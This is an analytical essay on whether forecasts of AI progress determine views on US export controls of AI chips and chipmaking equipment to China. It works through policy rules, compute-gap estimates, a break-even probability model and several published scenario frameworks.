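# Do AI timelines determine views on chip export controls?

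## Chip controls, AI timelines and the claim that links them

The United States limits the sale of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. It imposed the first broad limits in October 2022, and successive administrations have revised them many times since. Supporters argue that the limits preserve an American lead in a technology with military uses. Critics argue that they cost American companies sales and push China to build a chip industry that will one day compete with America's.

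People on both sides of the dispute over chip export controls often say that it stems from different forecasts of AI progress. In their view, people who expect AI to transform the economy or the balance of power within a few years will want to keep chips out of China during that time, while those who expect the change to take decades will worry more about lost markets and a stronger Chinese industry. The claim is plausible, but people use it loosely to mean quite different things, and telling these apart requires some background on the rules, the chips and the forecasts.

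### What the controls restrict

*Chip controls* are government limits on selling or renting out advanced AI chips abroad. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best known are designed by Nvidia, an American company, and made in Taiwan. Anyone exporting chips above a set level of performance to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. American law also covers many foreign-made chips, if they contain enough American content or their makers rely on American technology.

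Under a "presumption of denial", the bureau expects to refuse an application, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, a seller that meets the conditions has a real chance of approval. In January 2026 the bureau moved Nvidia's H200, then the company's second-best AI chip, and comparable chips from other firms from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions are that an independent American laboratory tests the chips, a 25 percent tariff applies as they pass through the United States, and shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

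Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in November 2026 that the H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that the United States allows Chinese buyers to have, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. But Beijing restricts imports of the H200 because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. When Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the chips, about 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

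A Chinese company can also use a chip without owning it, by renting time on one in somebody else's data centre, which lawyers call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. That changed on November 19, 2026, with the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that the threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Systems that only recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

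*Equipment controls* limit the sale of the machines needed to manufacture advanced chips. The most important are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies EUV machines. It has shipped none to China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). China has more than 300 of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese engineers have used them to make Ascend AI chips for the Chinese firm Huawei by exposing each silicon wafer several times, at higher cost and with fewer usable chips per wafer. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allied governments to stop sales of the most advanced DUV machines to China and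 end the servicing of machines already there.

A ban on chips reduces the computing power that Chinese firms can buy as soon as shipments stop, while a ban on chipmaking equipment affects how soon Chinese factories can make up the shortfall. Someone can support one without the other. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, would strengthen the equipment controls and drop the controls on finished chips. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, describes his position in a 2025 policy brief, *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. If a survey asked Thompson whether he supports "export controls", his answer would not show that he favors one kind and opposes the other.

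### Why chips matter

*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI models. During training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means having it answer questions or carry out tasks. A single answer takes little compute, but billions of them take a lot, and "reasoning" models use even more because they work through a problem at length before they answer. Sehgal and Harrison (2025) say in *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*, a report for the investment firm Contrary, that reasoning through a complex task can take over 100 times the compute of a conventional response.

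The chip analyst Dylan Patel, whom ICLE quotes, says that training a model does "effectively nothing" by itself. The economic growth and military advantage come from running it on a large scale. This shifts the case for chip controls somewhat, because even if a Chinese laboratory builds or copies an excellent model, a shortage of chips would still limit how many workers, firms or military units could use it at once.

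The experience of the Chinese company DeepSeek fits that view. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that was competitive with o1, a leading model from OpenAI. DeepSeek had worked with the H800, a version of an Nvidia chip that had slower links to other chips so that it would comply with the American limits of the time. To compensate, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips. So the controls did not prevent a strong model. But soon after the release, DeepSeek restricted outside developers' access to it. Sehgal and Harrison think it probably did so because it lacked the capacity to meet demand. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already said that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than a lack of money.

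Analysts often summarise the overall position as a *compute gap*, the ratio of the AI computing power available in the United States to that available to Chinese firms. Sehgal and Harrison, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the American share of the world's AI compute at 75 percent in March 2025 and China's at 14.1 percent, or a little over five to one. National shares measure the gap only roughly, because Chinese firms also rent capacity in other countries.

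### What an AI timeline is

An *AI timeline* is a person's belief about when a given level of AI will arrive. People usually state it as a single year, but since nobody knows the year, the full belief is a spread of probabilities over many years. For policy, that spread can matter more than the stated year.

Suppose two forecasters both give even odds that the AI in question will exist by the end of 2033. The first sees a 30 percent chance that it will exist by the end of 2028 and a 40 percent chance that it will not exist in 2050. The second expects steady progress and puts the chances at 5 percent by the end of 2028 and 95 percent by the end of 2038. A policy that helps only if the AI arrives by the end of 2028 is six times as likely to help by the first forecaster's estimate as by the second's. The first also has more reason to fear a policy whose downsides accumulate over decades. Calling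 the first forecaster's timeline "short" or "long" would leave out most of what matters.

Public statements rarely contain that much detail. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in January 2025 that extremely powerful AI could emerge in 2026 or 2027, but he gave no odds. In an interview that ICLE cites, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was pressed for a year. He started from the two years that company chiefs tend to mention, added a few because those chiefs have their own incentives, and arrived at 2030 or slightly later. That is a sensible way to pick a year, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks 2027 or 2045 is.

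The answer also depends on the definition. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. *Superintelligence* means AI that far surpasses people in nearly all intellectual tasks, so it cannot come before AGI and might come well after. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies and armies take time to reorganise around a new tool, so someone can consistently expect AGI in 2028 and transformative AI in 2045. *Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build better AI, up to the point where models create their successors without people. That could happen inside one company's data centres before it had much visible effect on the wider economy.

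These are easy to confuse. Sehgal and Harrison open their account of the chip dispute with two remarks about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had called 2025 the year of agents, while Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found the company, spoke of a decade of agents. Within two sentences, Sehgal and Harrison treat Brockman's remark as a forecast that transformative AI will arrive within five years, and Karpathy's as a forecast that it will take at least ten. But a person could agree with Brockman that agents became useful in 2025 and still hold the long timeline, because they think agents will need until 2040 to change the economy.

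Since September 2026, an executive order has told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, while keeping the existing legal definition, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports. The November rule on remote access therefore uses "SI semiconductors" to mean ordinary AI chips. An American official who talks about SI is not necessarily making a forecast about superintelligence.

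### Two statements of the claim

Sam Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed dozens of company staff, academics and officials for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, about how widely the United States should share its AI technology. He sorted their views into three strategies. Supporters of *control* want to keep advanced chips and models within a small club of close allies. This approach is most influential among security officials and analysts who expect AI's power to increase dramatically soon. Supporters of *diffusion* want American technology to spread quickly through foreign markets. They are mainly American businesses, along with analysts who expect powerful AI to emerge later and more gradually. Supporters of *leverage* would trade access to chips for concessions.

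The argument linking timelines to chip controls depends on the idea of a *decisive lead*, an advantage in AI so large that a rival cannot recover from it. If breakthroughs are close and come abruptly, whoever gets there first might gain such a lead, so even a brief delay to a competitor matters a good deal. Advocates of diffusion sometimes compare AI to electricity. In their view, AI spreads through an economy over decades, the countries that use it widely gain the most, and holding back a rival's chips for a year or two achieves little.

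Winter-Levy qualifies the claim, calling his groups "crude, stylized" and saying only that timing "often" divides the two camps. He names business interests ahead of long timelines as a source of support for diffusion, and a chipmaker can want to sell chips without having any forecast about AI. He attaches no particular timeline to the leverage group. His article is also mostly about exports to third countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Someone might well favour selling chips to Saudi Arabia to keep Chinese suppliers out, but oppose selling the same chips to China. His grouping therefore only partly fits the dispute over China.

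ICLE's brief deals with China directly and makes a stronger claim, calling the timeline for transformative AI the "most crucial factor" in determining the best policy. If such AI arrives within two or three years, denying China chips could limit its ability to use AI on a large scale during that critical period. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have learned to make its own advanced chips, and the controls will mostly have deprived American firms of revenue and sped up China's effort. ICLE does not recommend for or against controls, but presents the forecast as the first thing a government has to decide on.

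The two scenarios omit timelines that fall between them, such as Lambert's guess of 2030 or slightly later. That was about five years away when he made it, too late for the first scenario and too early for the second, and the brief offers no advice for a government that shares it. The argument also depends on a second forecast, about how fast China's own chipmaking will advance. ICLE acknowledges this at the outset, when it asks what China's capacity will be when transformative AI arrives. Two people with the same AI timeline could disagree about that and reach opposite views on export controls. Other writers add further unknowns. A framework by the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman treats the pace of AI as one of several unknowns.

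### Three versions of the claim

"It comes down to timelines" can be a normative claim that a person's timeline *should* settle their view on chip controls, because the best policy depends on the timeline. ICLE's brief makes this kind of claim, which could be right even if no one in Washington reasoned that way.

The descriptive version of the claim is that timelines *predict* policy views, so if you know when someone expects transformative AI, you can make a good guess at what they think of selling chips to China. Most of Winter-Levy's article is descriptive in this sense.

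The causal version is that timelines produce the views, so a person whose forecast changed would also change their mind about the policy. Winter-Levy moves to this version in his conclusion, predicting that a stark demonstration of a new AI capability would make control more appealing. Sehgal and Harrison go further, saying that successive rounds of American controls reflected "shifting views on AGI timelines", along with China's drive for independence in chips. Their evidence for the role of timelines is thin. They attribute the looser policy of mid-2025 partly to fading hopes of early AGI, but the main critic of the controls they quote is Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive and an interested party. He was speaking in November 2025, months after the policy decisions.

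A hypothetical example shows how much the three versions differ. Eight analysts vote on whether to ban sales of an advanced chip to China. Four expect transformative AI within three years, and four expect it after 2045.

Suppose ICLE's reasoning is correct and the ban is wise only if AI is near. Suppose also that the analysts vote only as their employers would like, and that each employer has as many early forecasters as late ones on its staff. Timelines should then settle the vote, but they neither predict nor affect it, so only the normative version of the claim is true.

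Now suppose the ban is a good idea on any timeline, perhaps because the Chinese army could use the chips in its existing weapons. The four early forecasters all made their careers in national security, where colleagues talk a lot about both sudden breakthroughs and the Chinese threat, and they vote for the ban. The four late forecasters come from the chip industry and vote against it. Every analyst's forecast predicts their vote, so the descriptive version is true. But an analyst who revised their forecast would still vote the same way. Career is a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both timelines and policy views, so the two move together without either causing the other.

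In the last case, the ban is still a good idea on any timeline, but all eight analysts reason from their forecasts, in opposite directions. Two of the early forecasters and two of the late ones think that a near arrival calls for a ban and a distant one for sales. The other four think the reverse, because cutting China off when AI is near might provoke it to move against Taiwan, whereas a distant arrival leaves time for a ban to work slowly and safely. The early forecasters then split two against two, and so do the late ones, so the forecast doesn't predict the vote. Yet changing any analyst's forecast from early to late, or from late to early, would flip that analyst's vote. Only the causal version of the claim is true here, and a poll would show no correlation between forecasts and votes.

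## How an arrival date changes the case for controls

The case for chip controls on a short timeline rests on a temporary advantage. Controls widen the compute gap between the US and China for as long as China cannot make enough good chips, but they also give Chinese companies and officials a strong reason to build a domestic chip industry, which will eventually narrow the gap. The benefit of controls therefore depends on whether transformative AI arrives before China catches up.

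The argument assumes that a lead in chips is valuable mainly for what AI can do with them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the controls are primarily about advanced AI and the compute it needs, and only secondarily about semiconductors. Someone who wanted to protect the chip industry for its own sake would have much less reason to care when AGI arrives.

"Catching up" here means that Chinese firms have enough compute that American controls no longer hold them back much, even if their chips are worse than Nvidia's. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that what matters is the quality of the chips multiplied by their quantity. A country with reasonably good chips can therefore make up some of the difference by producing more.

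### What controls cost if AI arrives late

Dylan Patel argued in February 2025, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, that if AI is not going to change society much in the next five or ten years, the controls are "absolutely guaranteeing that China will win long-term". China has plenty of engineers and can build power plants and data centres faster than the United States. It mainly lacks chips, and given enough time it will learn to make them. Over a short period, Patel thinks restricting compute is the only way for the United States to gain a sizable advantage, because neither country is short of talent. He expects AI to change society a great deal in the short to medium term, so by his own forecast the controls have a good chance of succeeding.

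In the same conversation, Nathan Lambert described how losing sales could eventually lead to losing the industry. Advanced chip factories are very expensive, and revenue from one generation of chips helps pay for the next. If Nvidia sells less and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, can't sell to China, both have less money and less demand to support the next generation. Meanwhile, China is investing heavily in its own production. Once it has more capacity than everyone else, it can also sell chips to the rest of the world, possibly at subsidised prices.

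Daniel Castro argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that this is already happening. He is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute partly funded by corporations. Five years earlier, he writes, Nvidia dominated the Chinese market for AI chips, and Chinese developers wrote their software for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. American controls have since shielded Huawei from foreign competition while it expanded its research and production. Castro grants that the controls have delayed Chinese projects, but he doesn't equate delays with strategic success. Someone with a short timeline, though, would count a delay at the right moment as success.

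The size of the loss is much less clear than these accounts suggest. ICLE cites an analysis of chipmaking equipment suppliers by SemiAnalysis, Patel's own research firm. According to the analysis, customers outside China made up for the lost business within a few quarters, and the first 24 months under the controls were among the best in history for American suppliers. The same probably applies to AI chips while they are scarce, because Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell in China. The danger is greatest if AI disappoints, demand falls outside China, and Nvidia needs the Chinese customers it has lost.

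Some of China's effort would have gone ahead anyway, so the loss should include only the additional effort that the controls cause. Castro himself notes that Chinese agencies have resisted a return to American suppliers even when Washington has eased the rules.

For equipment controls, the effect may even be the opposite. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) considers a case in which the Netherlands let ASML deliver an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in 2019. SMIC would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, and Western firms would have invested less in response. Under the controls, Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, the US commerce secretary told Congress. China had legally imported about a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024. The alternative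 history can't be tested, but EUV machines seem unlikely to have slowed SMIC down.

### Thompson's combination

Ben Thompson worries more about war than about market share. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), he argues that as long as China needs chips from TSMC, it has a strong incentive to leave Taiwan alone, because a war would probably destroy TSMC's factories. American controls weaken that incentive by forcing Chinese firms to manage without TSMC. The American AI industry, meanwhile, depends completely on Taiwan.

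Thompson would therefore let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let TSMC manufacture Huawei's designs. He would also close the loopholes in the equipment controls so that SMIC could not offer a good substitute. These measures are meant to make China more dependent on Taiwan. He thinks selling the chips would also keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and deny Huawei the customers it needs to build a rival platform.

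Thompson acknowledges that his plan would give China's AI companies what they need, and that stricter equipment controls might encourage China to develop its own machines. He accepts both, partly because DeepSeek's success made him doubt that the United States could cut China off from AI at all. In a follow-up on Stratechery, he conceded that ending the chip ban "might be a mistake" and hoped that people who wanted more restrictions would admit they could be wrong too. The plan also requires Beijing to let Chinese firms buy the chips, but Beijing has been restricting imports of the H200.

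ICLE uses Thompson to represent people who expect transformative AI to take a long time, but the plan doesn't depend on a late arrival. Thompson thinks an early arrival could make the chip ban more dangerous. Until now, China has been able to wait because its military and industrial position relative to the United States improves each year. If China expects the United States to develop militarily important AI soon while China remains cut off from advanced chips, it has a reason to act against Taiwan sooner. Controls could therefore do harm even if AI arrives early, and any attempt to weigh their harms and benefits has to account for this.

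### A break-even probability

The window argument fits into a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives before China catches up. Let *B* be the benefit of controls if it does, and *L* the loss if it does not, measured in the same units. The expected value of controls is then

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*), a threshold that depends only on the ratio of the loss to the benefit. If the loss would be a quarter as large as the benefit, the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent. If the two are equal, it is 50 percent.

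Two analysts who agree that *p* is 35 percent can therefore disagree about controls, if one thinks a lead in AI would be worth four times as much as the lost chip business and the other thinks the two are about equally important. The first would support controls and the second would oppose them. Conversely, someone who puts *p* at 25 percent can agree with someone who puts it at 80 percent that controls are worthwhile, if the first thinks the benefit is four times the loss. For someone who believes that the first country to build transformative AI could permanently dominate the others, *B* is so large that even a 5 percent chance may justify controls.

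Thompson's worry adds a term to this calculation. If controls also do harm *K* no matter when AI arrives, such as by raising the risk of war over Taiwan, they are worthwhile only when *p* is greater than (*L* + *K*)/(*B* + *L*). If *L* is a quarter of *B*, adding a *K* equal to *L* doubles the threshold from 20 to 40 percent.

The probability *p* combines a forecast of AI with a forecast of Chinese chipmaking, so it is also not an AI timeline. The chipmaking forecast can reverse what the AI forecast implies. For example, the two forecasters introduced earlier both give even odds of arrival by the end of 2033. One takes a very early arrival seriously but also sees a 40 percent chance of no arrival by 2050, while the other expects steady progress.

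If China catches up at the end of 2028, *p* is 30 percent for the forecaster who takes an early arrival seriously and 5 percent for the one who expects steady progress. If China catches up at the end of 2038, *p* is at most 60 percent for the first forecaster and 95 percent for the second. With the later date, the first forecaster has the weaker case for controls despite worrying more about the next two years, because that forecaster also thinks it quite likely that AI will stall until China has caught up.

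### When China might catch up

Estimates of the catch-up date vary about as much as AI timelines do. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Patel said China would certainly be able to make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps about 100 a year, though he said that number was a wild guess. He also expected China to have working EUV machines by then, but not to produce them in quantity. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working EUV machine to mass production in a chip factory. If Chinese firms took as long, they would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037.

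They could catch up in total compute before that by making large numbers of inferior chips. Later in 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel said that China's share of the world's new AI capacity had fallen from 30–35 percent in 2022 to less than 10 percent. He expects its chip production to start rising sharply in 2028. He thinks China could reasonably add 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2029, measured by the electricity data centres draw, but if most of the chips were Chinese, that might be worth only 20 gigawatts of American ones.

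The host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), concluded that the controls will have worked if AI begins to automate AI research while China is that far behind. Dylan Patel agreed only in part, saying that American investors are also more willing than Chinese ones to put vast sums into AI startups. Some of the gap would therefore exist without the controls and shouldn't count towards their benefit. He added that China would catch up "drastically" in semiconductors if AI progress turned out to be slower.

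In the earlier interview, the host summed up the matter as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins". Dylan Patel agreed, but he didn't think the US needed AGI to win. If data centres earn high returns, American companies will reinvest the money in more data centres and pull further ahead. If the returns are mediocre, the United States will have built a lot of capacity for little profit while China completed its own supply chain. On this account, a person could favour controls because they expect AI to be very profitable in the next few years, without having any opinion about superintelligence.

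McGuire is much more sceptical about China's progress than Castro. He believes that Huawei is probably stuck with a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, which Taiwan moved beyond years ago, so it can't improve its chips by packing in more transistors as Nvidia does. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and says that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. These figures compare single chips and don't account for how many each side makes.

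That difference is also large. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will together have less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Memory is one of the main obstacles. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started making the kind of high-speed memory that South Korean firms were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

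Castro's and McGuire's descriptions could both be accurate, since an industry can grow quickly from a very small base and remain far behind. But they imply quite different catch-up dates, so people who agree entirely about AI would get different values of *p* depending on which description they used.

### A test against projections to 2030

If the simplest form of the window argument is right, controls should be worth less the later AI arrives. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) includes projections we can use to check this for the years up to 2030.

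Rhodium Group, a research firm, compares two American policies. Under strict enforcement, the government cracks down on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for the H200. Under a more transactional policy, it lets Chinese firms rent American compute but directs that business to the large American cloud companies. Rhodium Group estimates the compute gap under each policy, counting all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. By 2030, the gap depends on how fast China's own chip production grows.

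| Year and Chinese chip production | Gap with strict enforcement | Gap with transactional policy | Benefit of enforcement, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12x | 7x | 0.8 |
| 2030, slow growth | 17x | 5x | 1.8 |
| 2030, fast growth | 5x | 3x | 0.7 |

The last column shows how many times the gap under the transactional policy would have to double to match the gap under enforcement. Doublings are a better measure than plain differences because AI models tend to improve each time their compute is multiplied, so going from 5x to 10x probably matters about as much as going from 10x to 20x.

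Rhodium Group writes that enforcement doubles the gap in 2027 from 6x to 12x, but also that the gap under the transactional policy peaks at 7x that year. The 6x may describe the situation before either policy takes effect. The table uses 7x because it compares the two policies. With 6x, the benefit in 2027 would be one full doubling.

If Chinese production grows slowly, enforcement is worth more than twice as many doublings in 2030 as in 2027, because Chinese firms would still depend heavily on foreign chips and the transactional policy would allow them a growing supply. If Chinese production grows fast, enforcement is worth roughly the same in 2030 as in 2027, or somewhat less starting from 6x. Moving the arrival of AI from 2027 to 2030 therefore makes less difference than China's chip output does. It does little to weaken the case for controls and may strengthen it considerably.

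Reading the table only across the rows can mislead, because each row uses the same level of Chinese production for both policies, whereas critics argue that controls make that production grow faster. If enforcement turned slow growth into fast growth, the right comparison for 2030 would be between 5x with enforcement and 5x without it, and the benefit would disappear.

A less extreme assumption gives an answer in between. If China has a 30 percent chance of fast growth under the transactional policy, and enforcement raises this to 60 percent, the average benefit in 2030 is about 0.9 doublings, compared with about 1.5 if enforcement had no effect on Chinese production. So the stimulus to Chinese industry could plausibly remove more than a third of the benefit. Even in the worst case, though, these figures don't show controls leaving the United States with a smaller gap by 2030. For controls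 to backfire in that sense, the damage would have to come after the projections end, and the projections don't cover AI that arrives in 2040.

The table compares stricter and looser controls, not controls and free trade, because Rhodium Group thinks the United States has to shut down smuggling and unregulated rentals under either policy. Rhodium also thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two.

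ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects Chinese compute to nearly double in a year, from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. At that rate, 0.8 doublings is very roughly a ten-month delay in compute. The delay in models may be shorter because Chinese developers can copy some American advances. How much the delay matters depends on what happens during those months.

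### When each kind of control takes effect

The window closes when China catches up, and it opens only some time after the government announces a new control, because the control takes time to change the compute gap.

Limits on remote access probably act fastest, since they can take away computing power that Chinese firms are already using. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some operators already providing services covered by the November 2026 rule need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue. A person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot told reporters that if the company lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

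ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* measures the rule's effect as the extra time Chinese firms will need to reach a given level of compute. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops delays China's most advanced AI computing by a little over a month as of the end of 2028. How much the rule will stop is the largest unknown in the model and explains about half the spread in its results. An exemption for recommendation systems could let a lot of rented compute through, depending on how officials interpret it. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times, which would cushion them against the rule.

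A ban on finished chips takes perhaps one to two years to affect new AI models. A company that can still buy chips needs about 6 to 12 months to obtain and install them, and then another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model. The ban affects a company's capacity to run existing models sooner, starting when the missing chips would have gone into service.

Equipment controls take longer to affect AI than controls on finished chips, because Chinese factories keep the machines they already have. After a ban, they add fewer production lines, which leads to fewer chips a few years later and less capable or less widely used AI a year or two after that. A reasonable guess is that a ban would take five years to have a noticeable effect on AI. Ending servicing, which the MATCH Act would also do, could work faster because it affects machines already running. Restrictions on memory chips and chip-design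 software probably take longer than controls on finished chips but less time than equipment controls.

These delays are the basis of an objection from the opposite direction to Castro's, that new controls are too late if transformative AI is only a year or two away. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and needed about five years to start production there. On a very short timeline, the factories that will supply the decisive chips already exist, the companies that will own those chips have mostly placed their orders, and arguing about industrial policy is a waste of effort. The second part of the objection is that if AI takes decades, chip policy doesn't matter much either, because the benefits will go to the countries that use AI the most, wherever the hardware is.

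The part of the argument about factories is convincing, but it applies to controls on equipment, not to controls on finished or rented chips. A chip that Nvidia doesn't ship in early 2027 is missing from a Chinese data centre by the end of that year. The argument also treats the timeline as a single date. Someone whose best guess is 2029 may still see a good chance of 2032 or 2034, and a control that begins to work in 2029 is useful in those cases.

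Another reply is that compute still matters after the AI exists. With equally good models and ten times the compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China, including ones that do research on the next model. A control that came too late to affect who built the first such model could still affect what each country can do with it. This also partly answers the claim about long timelines, since a country needs computing power to use AI widely. Chinese firms could rent that power abroad, but a foreign government can cut off a rental, as the November rule showed.

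The objection is stronger when it concerns what else a government might do with very little time. If the main danger is AI that escapes human control, and it could arrive within two years, then cooperation between Washington and Beijing may be worth more than a few extra months of lead. New controls could make that cooperation harder. In the formula, this is another *K*, a harm that doesn't depend on who wins the race. But people who take this danger seriously don't all reach the same conclusion. Rhodium Group describes an argument from Anthropic and others that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down as well, which is a reason for the strictest possible controls.

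### Whether support should peak in the middle

The two ends of the window have different consequences for people with different timelines. Suppose China catches up at the end of 2036, new chip controls begin to matter at the end of 2028, and *B* and *L* are equal. If AI arrives before the new controls begin to matter, those controls bring neither the benefit nor the loss. Controls already in force bring the benefit if AI arrives at any time up to the end of 2036.

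| Forecaster | AI by end of 2028 | AI in 2029–2036 | AI after 2036 or never | Value of keeping existing controls | Value of adding new controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 25% | 5% | +0.90 *B* | +0.20 *B* |
| Middle | 15% | 70% | 15% | +0.70 *B* | +0.55 *B* |
| Late | 5% | 20% | 75% | −0.50 *B* | −0.55 *B* |

Support for existing controls should rise steadily as timelines shorten. The early forecaster gains the most from keeping them, while the late forecaster would prefer to remove them. Support for new controls should peak among forecasters with middle timelines. The early forecaster still gains a little from new controls, because they think AI is unlikely to arrive late enough for the long-run loss to matter, but a modest risk of war or damage to cooperation could turn them against the controls. It would take more than twice as much expected harm to turn the middle forecaster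 against them.

The arrival date at which the case for a control is strongest depends on the type of control. A limit on remote access that takes effect within months follows almost the same pattern as an existing control, so people with very short timelines should support it most. New equipment controls take about five years to have an effect, so they should appeal most to people who expect transformative AI in the 2030s. They may also appeal to people with long timelines if they delay China's catching up beyond 2036.

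## What else a person must believe

Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2028 does not yet have a reason to favour or oppose chip controls. They would also need a view on how quickly China could copy the AI and what the leading country could do with it in the meantime, including whether it could keep the AI under control. In the break-even formula, these beliefs largely determine *B*, the benefit of controls if AI arrives before China catches up. *B* can be enormous, close to zero or even negative.

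### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the United States imposed its first broad chip controls. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, he and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, ask three questions. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or level off for a long time? Will breakthroughs be easy to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using AI and imitating American advances later?

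Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight worlds. In the worlds without superintelligence, AI is still impressive, but it does much better at some tasks, such as mathematics and coding, than at others, and its progress eventually hits limits. The table shows what Sullivan and Feldman say about export controls in each world.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice on export controls |
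|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten them "to the limits of enforceability", across the whole chip supply chain |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | No direct advice; protect compute, trained models and talent |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Nearly useless if China has its own computing stack; otherwise useful for buying time |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | No direct advice; the US might try to block others from reaching the frontier |
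| Five | Plateau | Hard | Racing | They "remain valuable", but should not hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| Six | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | No direct advice; keep critical parts of AI at home |
| Seven | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Less benefit, and possibly harmful in extreme cases |
| Eight | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | No direct advice |

Sullivan and Feldman give no direct advice on export controls in the four worlds where China isn't racing. Controls might still make sense in some of them. In World Two, for example, protecting American compute could easily include refusing to sell it. Sullivan and Feldman also expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, which would be late to start restricting chips.

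In the other four worlds, the ease of catching up matters at least as much as superintelligence. Controls are still valuable in World Five, which has no superintelligence, because China would struggle to replace what it can't buy. In World Three, which has superintelligence, chip controls would be "essentially useless" if China had developed its own chips and the systems needed to use them. If catching up is easy for some other reason, such as theft or *distillation* (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one), controls could still slow China down.

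Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely can have a stronger case for controls than someone who expects it, if she thinks catching up will be harder. For example, suppose China is certain to race, and controls are worth three units in World One, one unit in World Five and nothing in Worlds Three and Seven. One analyst sees an 80 percent chance of superintelligence, but only a 25 percent chance that catching up will be hard, because she expects China to make its own chips. Another mostly expects a plateau, with a 20 percent chance of superintelligence, and sees a 90 percent chance that catching up will be hard. Controls are worth 0.65 units to the first analyst and 1.26 to the second. The first would have the stronger case only if controls were worth more than about 33 times as much in World One as in World Five.

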